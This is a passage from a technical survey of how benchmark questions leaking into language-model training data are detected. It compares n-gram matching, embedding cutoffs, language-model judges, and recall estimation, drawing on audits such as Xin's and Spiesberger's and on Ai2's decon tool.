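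Yoneda and colleagues looked for contamination by checking whether each run of ten tokens in a question had a phrase in the corpus with a similarity of at least 0.6. They flagged the question if at least 80% of its runs had a match. Among 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, exact search flagged 338 and this soft search added 36. The researchers read all 36 and found seven false positives. Of the other 29, they classed 18 as the same question in slightly different words and 11 as the same template with different numbers.

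Most of the 18 differ from the benchmark by a comma or a word or two, such as "What do we call three consecutive strikes in bowling?" in place of "What do you call". One is doubtful because it is a passage about the ancient skeleton known as Kennewick Man that names the same law on Native American graves as an MMLU question but doesn't ask the question. The 11 templates include a MATH problem about two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The corpus has the same problem with 139 and 19 instead, followed by its solution.

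These are good results for near-verbatim copies, but among the odd-number questions the method would probably match the different problem, because "ten" and "twenty" are likely to have similar vectors. The reordered copy would score lower, because matching it means deleting four words and inserting four, each of which lowers the score. The method can't match the paraphrase because it compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", let alone "the first ten odd numbers" with "1, 3, 5 and so on through 19". The study doesn't estimate how many altered copies the soft search missed, so the 29 are a minimum.

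### Altered copies in a real training corpus

Spiesberger and colleagues found far more altered copies because they searched by meaning and used a much broader definition. The GPT-4 rule removed 6.5% of the CodeForces copies, and no other standard method they tried removed more. Anthropic's full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% of the CodeForces copies and 0.04% of the MBPP copies. MinHash at 0.8 combined with 13-word containment removed one of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs.

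The researchers had a language model sort all 1,150 CodeForces pairs and 1,200 of the MBPP pairs by type.

| Type of copy | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translated into another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Translated into another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
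| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The first four rows are copies in the ordinary sense, and they make up only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The standard methods miss most of these too. About 312 CodeForces pairs are ordinary copies, but all the methods together removed only 125 pairs of any kind, so they caught at most 40% of the ordinary copies. They missed at least 50 of the roughly 176 pairs that are almost verbatim. For MBPP, the methods together removed only 0.6% of all pairs, far below the 30% that are ordinary copies.

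The training experiments give some idea of how missed copies affect benchmark accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the murder mysteries in MuSR after ten training passes through 10,000 examples. In the last two rows, 500 of these examples are copies of mysteries from one half of the benchmark.

| Training data | Accuracy on the copied half | Accuracy on the other half |
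|---|---|---|
| No copies | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Altered copies | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| Exact copies | 99.2% | 65.6% |

Exact copies let the model memorise nearly every answer. Altered copies had a much smaller effect on the items they came from. They helped at least as much as exact copies on the other half of the benchmark, though the difference there is not statistically significant. Removing only the exact copies would therefore prevent the worst distortion of individual items but leave a gain of about ten points across the benchmark. An experiment with Olmo 3, a model with public training data, found a similar pattern on the programming problems in MBPP. Exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 points on the other, while altered copies raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points respectively.

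When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on corpus texts that were similar to benchmark items but not copies of them, its accuracy on MuSR stayed close to 66.0%. Accuracy on MBPP rose from 46.4% to 48.8%, which is within the margin of error. Accuracy on the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

The control for MuSR tested only loosely related text. The highest cosine between any corpus text and a MuSR item was about 0.4, and the researchers found nothing resembling a MuSR problem when they read the closest matches. The comparison shows that such text doesn't help, but not whether training on new murder mysteries that copy no test item would. Since copies of half the mysteries raised Olmo 3's accuracy equally on both halves, new mysteries might well have helped as much. In that case, the gain would come from practice with the format and not from leaked questions.

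Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the worked solutions that accompanied the copies. Olmo 3 reached 86 to 87% on MuSR with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5 and about 82% with solutions written by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

### Translated copies

A model can benefit from training on translated test questions, even though they share almost no wording with the originals. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, added Arabic translations of MMLU test questions to the training data of four small open models and tested the models on the English originals. All four improved as the share of translated questions rose from zero to 100%. Mistral 7B went from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama 3.2 from 33.2% to 43.1%, Gemma 3 from 22.0% to 28.4% and Qwen3 from 55.3% to 58.1%.

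Part of this may also be due to practice. The four training conditions differed only in how many translated test questions they included, and none used Arabic versions of other questions. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may mainly have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Results were mixed on a second benchmark, where the model finds the answer in a given passage, and Mistral's score collapsed at full exposure.

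A corpus search can miss translated benchmark items, and tests on the model itself don't reliably catch them either. Abbas and colleagues tried a standard test that looks for unusually confident predictions, and on MMLU it did worse than chance for every model. In *LogitTrace*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found similar weaknesses when they altered the questions put to a model instead of its training data. For one model, a test based on text predictability flagged 88% of contaminated problems in their original wording, 29% after rewording and 11% in French.

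Developers who translate their own training data can search it for benchmark items before translation. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a report on a corpus in 36 languages, describes removing matches from the English source documents before translating them, which flagged 34,969 documents. The English search can still miss paraphrases, and any it misses end up in every language. The method also doesn't catch translated test questions that were already on the web. To find those, a searcher can translate the benchmark and search once per language, or use a multilingual embedding model.

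### Combining filters

Each filter misses different kinds of copies, so one remedy is to run several and send the judge every pair that any of them selects. A copy is then lost only if all the filters miss it. However, this makes the list of candidates longer and, if the judge is imperfect, leads to more false reports.

Combining filters helps more when they differ more. For CodeForces, Spiesberger and colleagues tried five methods whose separate counts add up to about 222 removed pairs. The methods often removed the same pairs, so together they removed only 125 distinct pairs, compared with 75 for the best one alone. All five look for shared strings, so a sixth of the same type would probably add little. An embedding filter should add more, because it can find copies that share no strings. Xin compares every training item with every benchmark item by both shared strings and embeddings.

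*IronLLM* (2026), a report on compact language models for robots and similar devices, uses 5-word runs to search the pretraining corpus and embeddings to search the fine-tuning data. The 5-word runs are short enough to find the reordered odd-number question, which shares two of them with the original. But a paraphrase in the much larger pretraining corpus goes undetected, because the embedding search covers only the fine-tuning data.

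The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes a pipeline with a different gap. Its embedding stage keeps only candidates with a cosine between 0.75 and 0.95, on the grounds that exact matching has already found anything closer. The reordered question is not an exact match and shares no run of eight words with the original. If its cosine is above 0.95, which is quite possible for two sentences with the same words, every stage misses it. Removing the upper limit would close the gap, but the pipeline would then find some copies twice.

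Adding a second order-sensitive stage doesn't help with reordering. *MeditronFO* (2026), a report on medical language models, describes a filter that requires a shared run of eight tokens, followed by a token-by-token alignment. The alignment removes chance overlaps and tolerates light rewording, but a short question that has lost all its eight-token runs never reaches it. The low contamination rates that developers report may leave out such copies. *K2-Horizon* reports that at most 0.026% of documents in any of its datasets are contaminated, but that figure covers only copies that share an 8-gram with a test item.

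### Sorting the words first

Another remedy is to sort the words of both texts alphabetically before comparing them. The original odd-number question and its reordered copy both become "first is numbers odd of sum ten the the what". Even exact matching then finds the copy, and existing string-matching software needs no changes.

Sorting causes trouble when the verifier allows edits. The "twenty" version differs from the original by one substitution. After sorting, that substitution becomes a deletion of "ten" before "the the" and an insertion of "twenty" after it, so the edit distance rises from 1 to 2. A filter that sorts the words and allows one edit would therefore discard a pair that an ordinary edit-distance verifier accepts. Bag distance is safer because it also ignores order but never overestimates the number of edits.

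A reordered question is even harder to find inside a longer page. Sorting the whole page scatters the question's words among the others, so the program has to sort short windows instead. For a ten-word question, it can sort every ten-word window and look each one up, which finds a pure reordering but fails if someone has added or removed a word. Shorter windows don't solve this, because they can miss even a pure reordering. The original and the reordered question each contain three eight-word windows, and no window in one has the same words as any window in the other.

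Sorting also makes some different questions identical. "Subtract 3 from 5" and "Subtract 5 from 3" contain the same words, but their answers are 2 and −2. The verifier therefore must compare the original texts and still accept reordered copies. If it measures edit distance in the original order, it rejects the reordered copies that sorting found.

### Embeddings followed by a judge

Yang and colleagues proposed the most promising remedy for paraphrases, an embedding filter followed by a language model that judges each candidate. In their MMLU tests it scored an F1 of 0.94 to 0.99 on reworded and translated questions. However, half the pairs in those tests were copies. Precision falls as copies become rarer, and a real candidate list may contain very few.

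Developers now use this design on their training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's open models, describes searching the post-training data for items from 30 benchmarks. Two simple similarity measures select the candidates, and a language model checks each one. According to the report, it is useful to look beyond verbatim copies because developers use benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to keep, and contamination can lead them to release a worse one.

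Embedding is the main obstacle to searching a full corpus. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre processors to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, the 6 terabytes of Olmo 3's main pretraining dataset would take about 46 days, which is why they embedded only a 1% sample. The search cannot find copies outside that sample, whatever the cutoff. It also misses copies that rank below the last candidate checked, and short questions whose meaning barely affects the vector of the long passage containing them.

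The judge also misses some copies, mostly broader problems that include the test item. To reduce the cost of judging, Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models on the judge's decisions. On held-out pairs, a quarter of which were copies, these models found 84% of the CodeForces copies and 89% of the MBPP copies, with a precision of at least 97%. If only 1% of the candidates were copies, the same error rates would give the MBPP model a precision of about 56%, so a stronger judge would still have to check what it flags. Both models are also likely to repeat the mistakes in the first judge's labels.

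An embedding filter will almost certainly pass the "twenty" version too, since the two questions differ in only one number. Whether the judge then counts it as a copy depends on how its instructions define one.

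## How fixed cutoffs perform when matches are checked by hand

Developers who search by embedding often choose one round number, such as a cosine of 0.8 or 0.95, and apply it to every benchmark. Xin tested this practice on mathematics problems by having two people label a sample of the pairs that different rules would flag. No cosine cutoff reached Xin's target precision, and most of the sampled removals under the lowest cutoff were mistakes.

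### Xin's audit of mathematics corpora

The audit covered sixteen open collections of problems for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions with checkable answers. Xin compared them with GSM8K, 500 questions from MATH, and four small sets of AIME and AMC competition questions. A pair became a candidate if the two texts shared enough wording or if their embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small open model, had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80.

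Xin grouped the 21,796 candidate pairs by corpus, benchmark, cosine band and the rules that flagged them, then took at most two pairs from each group, for a total of 594. The reviewers did not see the scores, the corpus name or each other's labels. They counted a text as a copy if it reworded the test item or gave away its solution, but not if it used the same template with different numbers. The reviewers agreed on 89% of the pairs, and a third review settled the other 63.

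Before anyone labelled a pair, Xin split the sample into 448 calibration pairs, for choosing a cutoff, and 146 held-out pairs, for testing it on corpora and questions absent from the calibration pairs. Xin also decided in advance to choose the lowest of five cutoffs, from 0.80 to 0.98, that had a precision of at least 90% on the calibration pairs, counting every "uncertain" label as an error. None of the cutoffs met this requirement, and the best, 0.90, had a precision of 21%.

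The table leaves out the uncertain pairs. Each label counts in proportion to the number of candidates it represents.

| Rule | Precision, calibration | Recall, calibration | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 9% | 100% | 7% |
| Word overlap | 18% | 26% | 70% | 30% |
| Word overlap, or cosine of 0.80 | 5% | 100% | 16% | 99% |
| Word overlap, or cosine of 0.85 | 11% | 92% | 28% | 97% |
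| Word overlap, or cosine of 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 67% | 88% |
| Word overlap, or cosine of 0.95 | 21% | 39% | 82% | 63% |
| Word overlap, or cosine of 0.98 | 21% | 32% | 70% | 30% |
| Language-model judge | 95% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The word-overlap rule accepts exact matches, pairs with a 13-gram coverage of at least 0.5, and pairs with an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7. The judge-based rule accepts exact matches and pairs that a language model labeled as the same problem or as one problem including the other. For pairs the model never judged, it requires either very high word overlap or both a cosine of at least 0.95 and the same final answer. Only the judge-based rule had both high precision and high recall. It met the 90% target on the held-out part, with 94%, but missed it on the calibration part, with 81% when uncertain labels count as errors.

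The target was in fact out of reach for any cosine cutoff, because each cosine rule also removes everything that the word-overlap rule removes. The calibration figures imply about 235 copies among the candidates, and word overlap alone wrongly flags 285 pairs. A perfect cosine test that added every remaining copy and no errors would therefore have brought precision to only

$$\frac{235}{235 + 285} = 45\%.$$

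The same calculation on the held-out part gives a ceiling of 88%. So the audit shows that this combination of rules fails, but it doesn't rule out a cosine cutoff that works alone.

A fairer way to test the cosine is to count only the pairs it adds to those that word overlap had already flagged. Based on Xin's figures, about 33% of the pairs added at 0.95 were copies in the calibration part, against 97% in the held-out part. At 0.90, the shares were 25% and 65%. The embedding model, the reviewers and the definition of a copy were the same in both parts. Copies were more common among the held-out candidates (11% against 4%), but that explains only a little of the gap at 0.95. The rest may come from differences between the corpora or from chance, since a few labels strongly affect the percentages. Either way, a developer who had tuned the cutoff on one part would have badly misjudged its precision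 on the other.

A training item in a wrong pair may still be correctly removed, because it may copy a different test question. Xin therefore drew a second sample of 80 training items, five from each corpus, and had the reviewers check every candidate pair that involved them. The 0.80 rule would remove 59 of the 80. Of those 59, 52 (88%) had no pair that was a copy, and two more stayed unresolved. At 0.85, 19 of 25 removals were wrong, and at 0.90, three of seven were. The same item is the only wrong removal at both 0.95, where it is one of five removals, and 0.98, where it is one of four. The word-overlap rule removes this item, so no cosine cutoff can prevent the error.

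The judge-based rule removed six of the 80 items, with no confirmed mistakes and one unresolved case. Six removals are too few to establish much, because even if 39% of the rule's removals were wrong, six correct ones in a row would still happen one time in twenty. The 88% also applies only to the sample, because Xin took five items from each corpus regardless of its size. Across all the corpora, the judge-based rule removes 1,314 items, and the 0.80 rule removes more than twelve times as many.

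### When 0.8 usually does mean a copy

Spiesberger and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with programming problems. They sampled pairs from the 0.1% of training texts closest to each test item, used a language model to label the duplicates, and plotted the share of duplicates in each band of cosine similarity. The share rose from near zero at the low end to between 60 and 85% above a similarity of 0.8.

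Much of the disagreement comes from Spiesberger and colleagues' broad definition of a duplicate, since only 27 to 30% of their classified pairs are copies in the ordinary sense. If that share also held above a cosine of 0.8, a reader who counted only those copies would accept 16 to 26% of the pairs, which is close to Xin's held-out result. The true figure is probably higher, because near-verbatim copies tend to have the highest cosines.

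The embedding models differ too. Spiesberger and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as Xin's. One model may routinely give unrelated problems a cosine score that another gives only to close paraphrases. Even with a single model, the best cutoff depends on the task. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same embedding model as Xin to test whether language models' existing knowledge included the evidence that human fact-checkers had cited. It compared every cutoff from 0 to 1 with human labels for 180 claims. Agreement was highest at about 0.6, far below the level at which most of Xin's matches were wrong, and even there the score disagreed with the labels on 18% of the claims. The score averages over several pieces of evidence and measures knowledge instead of copying, so neither study's cutoff would suit the other.

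Subject matter has a similar effect. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* notes that texts about computer security tend to score high against each other because they share a specialised vocabulary. For example, the embedding search matched the question "How do you prevent SQL injection?" to a request in the training data for a short article on input validation. The developers raised their cutoff to 0.8 for this reason and had a language model check matches. The table gives the share of each benchmark's items that the embedding search flagged in a training set, and the share left after the check.

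| Benchmark and training set | Flagged by embedding | Upheld by the judge | Share of flagged items upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K in OpenOrca | 90.6% | 0.8% | 1% |
| CyberMetric-500 in Tülu 3 | 28.0% | 0.6% | 2% |
| GSM8K in Tülu 3 | 83.0% | 4.4% | 5% |
| HumanEval in Tülu 3 | 100% | 46.3% | 46% |
| CTIBench-RCM in Primus-Reasoning | 91.5% | 74.9% | 82% |
| MATH in Open-Platypus | 99.8% | 91.0% | 91% |

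The developers say the judge checked a subset of the matches, so the share of matches it upheld may be too low for some training sets, but this is unlikely to explain a range from 1 to 91%. The makers of the two training sets at the bottom had disclosed including benchmark material. Most matches above the cutoff were real only where copies were plentiful.

Bayes' rule gives the reason. Let $\pi$ be the share of copies among all the pairs compared, $g_1(s)$ the frequency of score $s$ among copies, and $g_0(s)$ its frequency among other pairs. Then

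$$P(\text{copy} \mid s) = \frac{\pi\, g_1(s)}{\pi\, g_1(s) + (1-\pi)\, g_0(s)}.$$

The embedding model affects only $g_1$ and $g_0$. The share $\pi$ depends on the corpus, the benchmark and the definition of a copy, and it varies widely. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate a given MBPP problem. In Xin's corpora, the judge-based rule removed about 4 in 10 million items per test question. If some score were 100,000 times as common among copies as among other pairs, copies would make up 98% of the pairs at that score with the MBPP share, but only 4% with Xin's.

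No cutoff can cleanly separate copies from other pairs if their scores overlap. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) found such an overlap in *FineVision* when they compared training images with the images in 66 benchmarks. After manual tuning, they settled on a single cosine cutoff of 0.95. The pairs just above it included charts drawn from one template with different numbers, which they classed as false matches, and the pairs just below it included hand drawings that they classed as missed duplicates. A higher cutoff would miss more drawings, and a lower one would flag more charts. They released the collection with the flagged images still in it, because a high score did not prove that a sample was contaminated.

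### The number of pairs above a cutoff

A fixed cutoff also makes the amount of verification work unpredictable. Hu and colleagues counted how many neighbours each query had above the cutoff in Tencent's four image collections. Tencent had set a separate cutoff for each collection after sampling.

| Collection | Cosine cutoff | Queries with no neighbour above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes containing text | 0.93 | 90.8% |
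| Web pages | 0.85 | 75.1% |
| Science and mathematics web pages | 0.90 | 66.9% |
| Tables | 0.93 | 29.5% |

The scene and table searches use the same embedding model and the same cutoff. Nine in ten scene queries produce nothing to verify, while a quarter of the table queries have at least 50 neighbours, which brings the average to at least 13 candidates per table query. Many of these neighbours may not be duplicates, since tables with the same layout look alike whatever they contain. A searcher who estimated the amount of checking from the scenes would not have planned for enough of it on the tables.

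In a benchmark search, false candidates can outnumber copies even when the filter hardly ever makes a mistake. Take a trillion pairs, of which 100 are copies, and a filter that finds all 100 and wrongly passes one unrelated pair in 100 million. The expected number of false candidates is

$$10^{12} \times 10^{-8} = 10{,}000,$$

so precision is $100/10{,}100$, or about 1%. To reach 90%, the filter could pass only 11 false candidates, or about one in 90 billion. Searching a corpus ten times as large would bring ten times as many false candidates but not necessarily any more copies. A cutoff that worked well in a pilot on a small corpus can therefore fail on the full one, even if the new text is of exactly the same kind.

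A verifier can remove most of the false candidates. If it accepts 1% of them, 100 false candidates remain, as many as there are true copies. That is still too many errors to delete text automatically, but the list is short enough for a person to read.

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, an open programming model, which made about 1.7 trillion pairs. MinHash and a Jaccard cutoff of 0.7 on 2-grams left 6,643 pairs, and two of the team's eight annotators read each one. They confirmed copies of 1,530 benchmark items in Python, Java and C or C++. Each of those items appears in at least one true pair, so at least 23% of the flagged pairs were copies. Up to 77% may have been false, even though the filter's false-positive rate across all the pairs compared was at most three in a billion.

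Zhou and colleagues could read every candidate because there were only a few thousand. They chose the cutoff of 0.7 after small trials, and the annotators read nothing below it. The average leakage rates they reported, from 0.7% for C and C++ to 4.8% for Python, therefore leave out any copy that scored below the cutoff.

Tests on randomly chosen pairs can make a filter look far more precise than it will be in use. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) benchmarks five methods for deciding whether two company names belong to the same group. On random non-matching pairs, all five had a false-positive rate of 0.0%. On non-matching pairs chosen because their names looked alike, the rates ran from 1.0 to 6.5%, with the embedding method the worst. The pairs that reach a verifier have already passed a similarity filter, so they resemble the look-alike pairs. But an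 error rate measured only on look-alikes would also be misleading if applied to a trillion mostly unrelated pairs.

### Estimating what the search missed

Precision is fairly easy to check by labeling some of the reported pairs, but recall is harder because it also depends on the copies the filter discarded.

Xin's figures measure recall only among the candidates. The 100% for a cosine of 0.80 on the calibration part was almost guaranteed, because any pair with a cosine of at least 0.80 became a candidate. The rule could miss only copies that became candidates through shared wording alone. About 1% of the copies in the held-out part were of this kind, which confirms that copies with a lower cosine exist. The audit can't show how many others shared too little wording to become candidates. If the candidate stage had found only half of the copies in the corpora, the table would be the same,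 but the judge-based rule's recall of 98% among the candidates would be 49% over the corpora.

Hu and colleagues' fast and exhaustive searches used the same embeddings and cutoff, so both miss any paraphrase that scores below the cutoff, and these misses don't lower the reported recall.

To estimate recall over the corpus, the searcher has to label pairs from below the cutoff as well. Choosing them at random from the whole corpus is impractical, because with 100 copies in a trillion pairs, a reader would have to label ten billion pairs, on average, to find one. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017) point out in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* that sampling only the filter's candidates avoids this labour but introduces a hidden bias. They recommend dividing the pairs into strata, or bands of similar score, and sampling some bands much more heavily than others. Each label then gets a weight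 that corrects for the uneven sampling.

In the simplest version, the weight $w_i$ of pair $i$ is one divided by its chance of being in the sample. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the reader calls the pair a copy and 0 otherwise, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the filter passed it and 0 otherwise. The estimated recall of the filter is

$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i\, a_i}{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}.$$

The next table works through an invented example with a candidate cutoff of 0.8.

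| Filter score | Pairs | Pairs labelled | Copies among them | Weight of each label | Estimated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 10,000 | 200 | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 1,000,000 | 500 | 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Below 0.6 | about $10^{12}$ | 1,000 | 0 | about $10^9$ | 0 |

The filter seems to have caught 40 of 42 copies (95%) if the weights are ignored, but the weighted estimate is 2,000 of 6,000 (33%). The weighted estimate is lower because the two missed copies are in the middle band, where each stands for 2,000.

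They also make the estimate very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the middle band runs from about 500 to 14,000 copies, so recall could be between 12% and 80%. A single labelling mistake in that band would change the estimate by 2,000 copies. The reviewers in Xin's audit disagreed on one pair in nine, so it makes sense to have a second person check every apparent copy found below the cutoff. Most of the other extra labelling should go to the middle band, where it would narrow the interval most.

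Ignoring the weights causes an error that a larger sample doesn't reduce. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022), a study of record matching in a patent database, simulated data with a known error rate and compared several ways of estimating precision. When 20% of the records were wrongly assigned, the estimate that ignored the sampling method was about 37 percentage points too high at sample sizes of 100, 200 and 400. An estimate that corrected for the sampling method was within half a point of the true value on average.

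Marchant and Rubinstein use the labels to guide the sampling. After each label, their program updates its estimate of how common matches are in each band and shifts the next draws towards the bands where a label would be most informative. It gives every band some chance of selection, because a band it never samples could contain any number of matches. In one test with 3,000 non-matching pairs for every match, this reduced the labelling needed by 83%. A corpus search can have ten billion non-matching pairs for every copy, so a saving of that size would still leave an impossible amount of labelling in the lowest band.

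Finding no copies in a band doesn't mean that it has none. If a share $p$ of the pairs are copies, the chance that $n$ random pairs include none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

In the example, finding no copies among 1,000 labelled pairs from the lowest band puts the upper limit on the share of copies in that band at 0.3%. Across a trillion pairs, that allows up to three billion copies. To show that fewer than 100 remained, a reader would have to label 30 billion pairs and find none. Labelling can therefore measure recall down to some score, but not over a whole corpus.

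Planting copies avoids the shortage of positives. The searcher alters some benchmark items in known ways, inserts them into the corpus and runs the search as usual. The share it finds estimates its recall for that kind of alteration. By the $3/n$ rule, if the search finds all 300 planted paraphrases, its miss rate for paraphrases of that type is probably below 1%. The copies should go inside ordinary pages before the program splits the text into passages, since the search may miss a question in a long document that it would easily find alone.

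The altered copies that Spiesberger and colleagues made for their training experiments could serve this purpose. For each MBPP problem, they had a language model write five paraphrases at once and told it to make them as different from each other as possible. They also had it write alternative solutions, and kept only those that passed the benchmark's tests and differed enough from the earlier solutions. For the murder mysteries in MuSR, they generated new stories from the original logical structure. Checks like these matter because an alteration that accidentally changes the answer isn't a copy, so missing it isn't an error. The searcher should also keep the planted copies that the filter finds easily, because discarding them, as Yang and colleagues did to expose weak detectors, would make the estimate of recall too low.

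Tests with planted copies don't measure how common each kind of alteration is in the corpus. Suppose a search finds 99% of planted near-verbatim copies and 40% of planted paraphrases. Its recall is 81% if 70% of the real copies are near-verbatim and the rest are paraphrases, but 58% if those proportions are reversed. Labelling pairs from below the cutoff gives some evidence about the mix, but only for copies that score high enough to be sampled.

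## Cutoffs that depend on length and rare wording

A single cutoff also treats short and long questions alike, although the same overlap is much weaker evidence of copying when the question is short. "What is the capital of Peru" shares five of its six words, in the same order, with "What is the capital of France", but it is a different question. Half of the question about France is "what is the", which occurs on a great many pages, whereas unrelated text hardly ever contains half the words of a 100-word problem about a farmer, three fields and the price of barley.

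Wording matters as well as length. The phrase "cars and 73 motorcycles", from a word problem that Singh and colleagues examined, is shorter than "what is the sum of the", but it points much more clearly to a particular question.

Decon, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), adjusts for both. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe using it to remove benchmark items from the training data of Ai2's open models. They ran it on the data for midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage after the main pretraining, and for a later stage with longer documents. They focused on these stages because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

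### Weighting by rarity

Decon measures how many of an item's n-grams occur in a stretch of training text, but rare n-grams count for more. The weight is the inverse document frequency (IDF), which is usually

$$w(x) = \log \frac{N}{n_x},$$

where $N$ is the number of benchmark items and $n_x$ is the number that contain the n-gram $x$. If $B$ is the set of n-grams in the item and $T$ the set in the training text, the overlap is the share of the item's total weight that the training text contains:

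$$O = \frac{\sum_{x \in B \cap T} w(x)}{\sum_{x \in B} w(x)}.$$

The examples below treat each word as one token and use runs of five tokens. The sample settings on *Contamination Detection*, the page for a Python version of decon, use the same run length. The question "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers" has six such runs. The table uses invented counts for a set of 100,000 items, and its logarithms are base 10.

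| Run | Items that contain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| what is the sum of | 1,000 | 2 |
| is the sum of the | 1,000 | 2 |
| the sum of the first | 100 | 3 |
| sum of the first ten | 1 | 5 |
| of the first ten odd | 1 | 5 |
| the first ten odd numbers | 1 | 5 |

The version with "twenty", which has a different answer, keeps the three common runs. These are half of the runs but have only $7/22 = 0.32$ of the weight. The reworded copy, "Find the total of the first ten odd numbers", keeps only the last two runs, which are a third of the runs but have $10/22 = 0.45$ of the weight. Weighting therefore ranks the reworded copy above the version with "twenty", while a plain count ranks it below. An exact copy scores 1 whatever the weights are.

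The tool in NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination/Deduplication* takes a cruder approach and ignores n-grams that match too often. All other n-grams in effect get equal weight, so an n-gram just below the limit counts as much as a unique one.

### How decon searches a corpus

The search works as follows:

1. Split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and a passage. Only the question is compulsory.
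2. Build an index in memory that lists the items containing each n-gram.
3. Read through each training document and look up an n-gram at regular intervals.
4. When one is in the index, look up the neighbouring n-grams to the left and right, and record which of them belong to the same items.
5. Compute the weighted overlap for each item's question, and drop the item if the overlap is too low.
6. For the remaining items, search nearby for the answer and passage, and combine the overlaps into one score.

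A multiple-choice question normally becomes one entry for each option, including the wrong ones, according to Decon's guide to preparing the items, *Evaluation Dataset Management*. The bundled copy of MMLU therefore has 63,432 entries. A first version of the tool matched the option labels A, B, C and D. Ettinger and colleagues improved its precision by matching the full text of the options instead.

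The index can stay in memory because benchmarks are tiny compared with training corpora. Most n-grams in the corpus occur in no benchmark item, so the program can usually move on after one lookup. The sampling in step 3 saves more time but can miss very short questions. If the program looks up the five-word run starting at every fifth word, it will check at least one run from any copied stretch of nine words. An exact copy of "What is the capital of France" contains only two five-word runs, so the program misses it at three of every five possible starting positions in the document.

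Suppose the sampled run is "the sum of the first", which occurs in 100 items, so all 100 become active. One word to the right, the run is "sum of the first ten", which occurs in only one of them, so each of the other 99 gets a miss. An item is dropped after 11 misses, and the expansion ends when no items are left or the document ends. One changed word causes five misses and a gap of six new words causes ten, so an item stays active after either. Ettinger and colleagues don't state whether the count restarts after a match. If it doesn't, a third isolated change on one side of the first hit ends the expansion, however long the item is.

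Some n-grams are so common in benchmarks that a hit on one rarely turns out to be part of a copy. When the program hits one of these "hot" n-grams, it moves forward one token at a time until it reaches a miss or a less common hit, instead of expanding around the hot one. This avoids a long comparison when a passage only shares a stock opening, and the program still checks the distinctive words that follow.

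Because decon records which n-grams it found but never aligns the two texts, it tolerates reordering, but only in long items. A 100-word problem with its halves swapped keeps 92 of its 96 n-grams and scores about 0.96. The reordered odd-number question keeps only two of its six n-grams and scores 0.45.

The whole process is fast. Ai2's *Contamination Detection*, the tool's README, describes an example search of 30 gigabytes of web text, containing 5.2 million documents. Building the index took 39 seconds, and reading the text took 176 seconds. The search flagged 1,851 documents. At the same speed, a billion documents would take about nine and a half hours.

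### Question, answer and passage

The question gets most of the weight in the final score. The last column of the table gives the lowest question overlap that can still produce a total of 0.8 if the answer and passage match perfectly. The Python version's sample settings use 0.8 as the threshold.

| Parts of the item | Question | Answer | Passage | Lowest question overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.00 | – | – | 0.80 |
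| Question and answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.73 |
| Question and passage | 0.85 | – | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

Step 5 applies this kind of minimum and drops items below it early. Those items couldn't reach the threshold even if their answer and passage matched perfectly, so the filter loses no matches. The reasoning is the same as in the lossless filters for edit distance, applied to a weighted score.

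The weights also mean that a perfect question match with no answer nearby scores 0.75, below the 0.8 threshold. Ettinger and colleagues require the answer to appear near the question, but they also say that a strong match on an informative question is enough, which would need a lower threshold. The choice matters because many leaked questions appear without their answers, as Xu and colleagues found.

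Short questions get less weight. If the question has $N_q$ distinct n-grams and $N_q$ is below 20, the program multiplies its weight by

$$C_q = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{N_q}{20}$$

and moves the rest to the other parts. One of the paper's sample items asks "What year was the Eiffel Tower constructed?" and includes a short passage about the tower. The question has three runs of five words, so $C_q$ is 0.575 and its weight falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The answer and passage now make up the other 0.60. This is sensible, since many people have asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, but a page with the same question, passage and answer probably comes from the benchmark.

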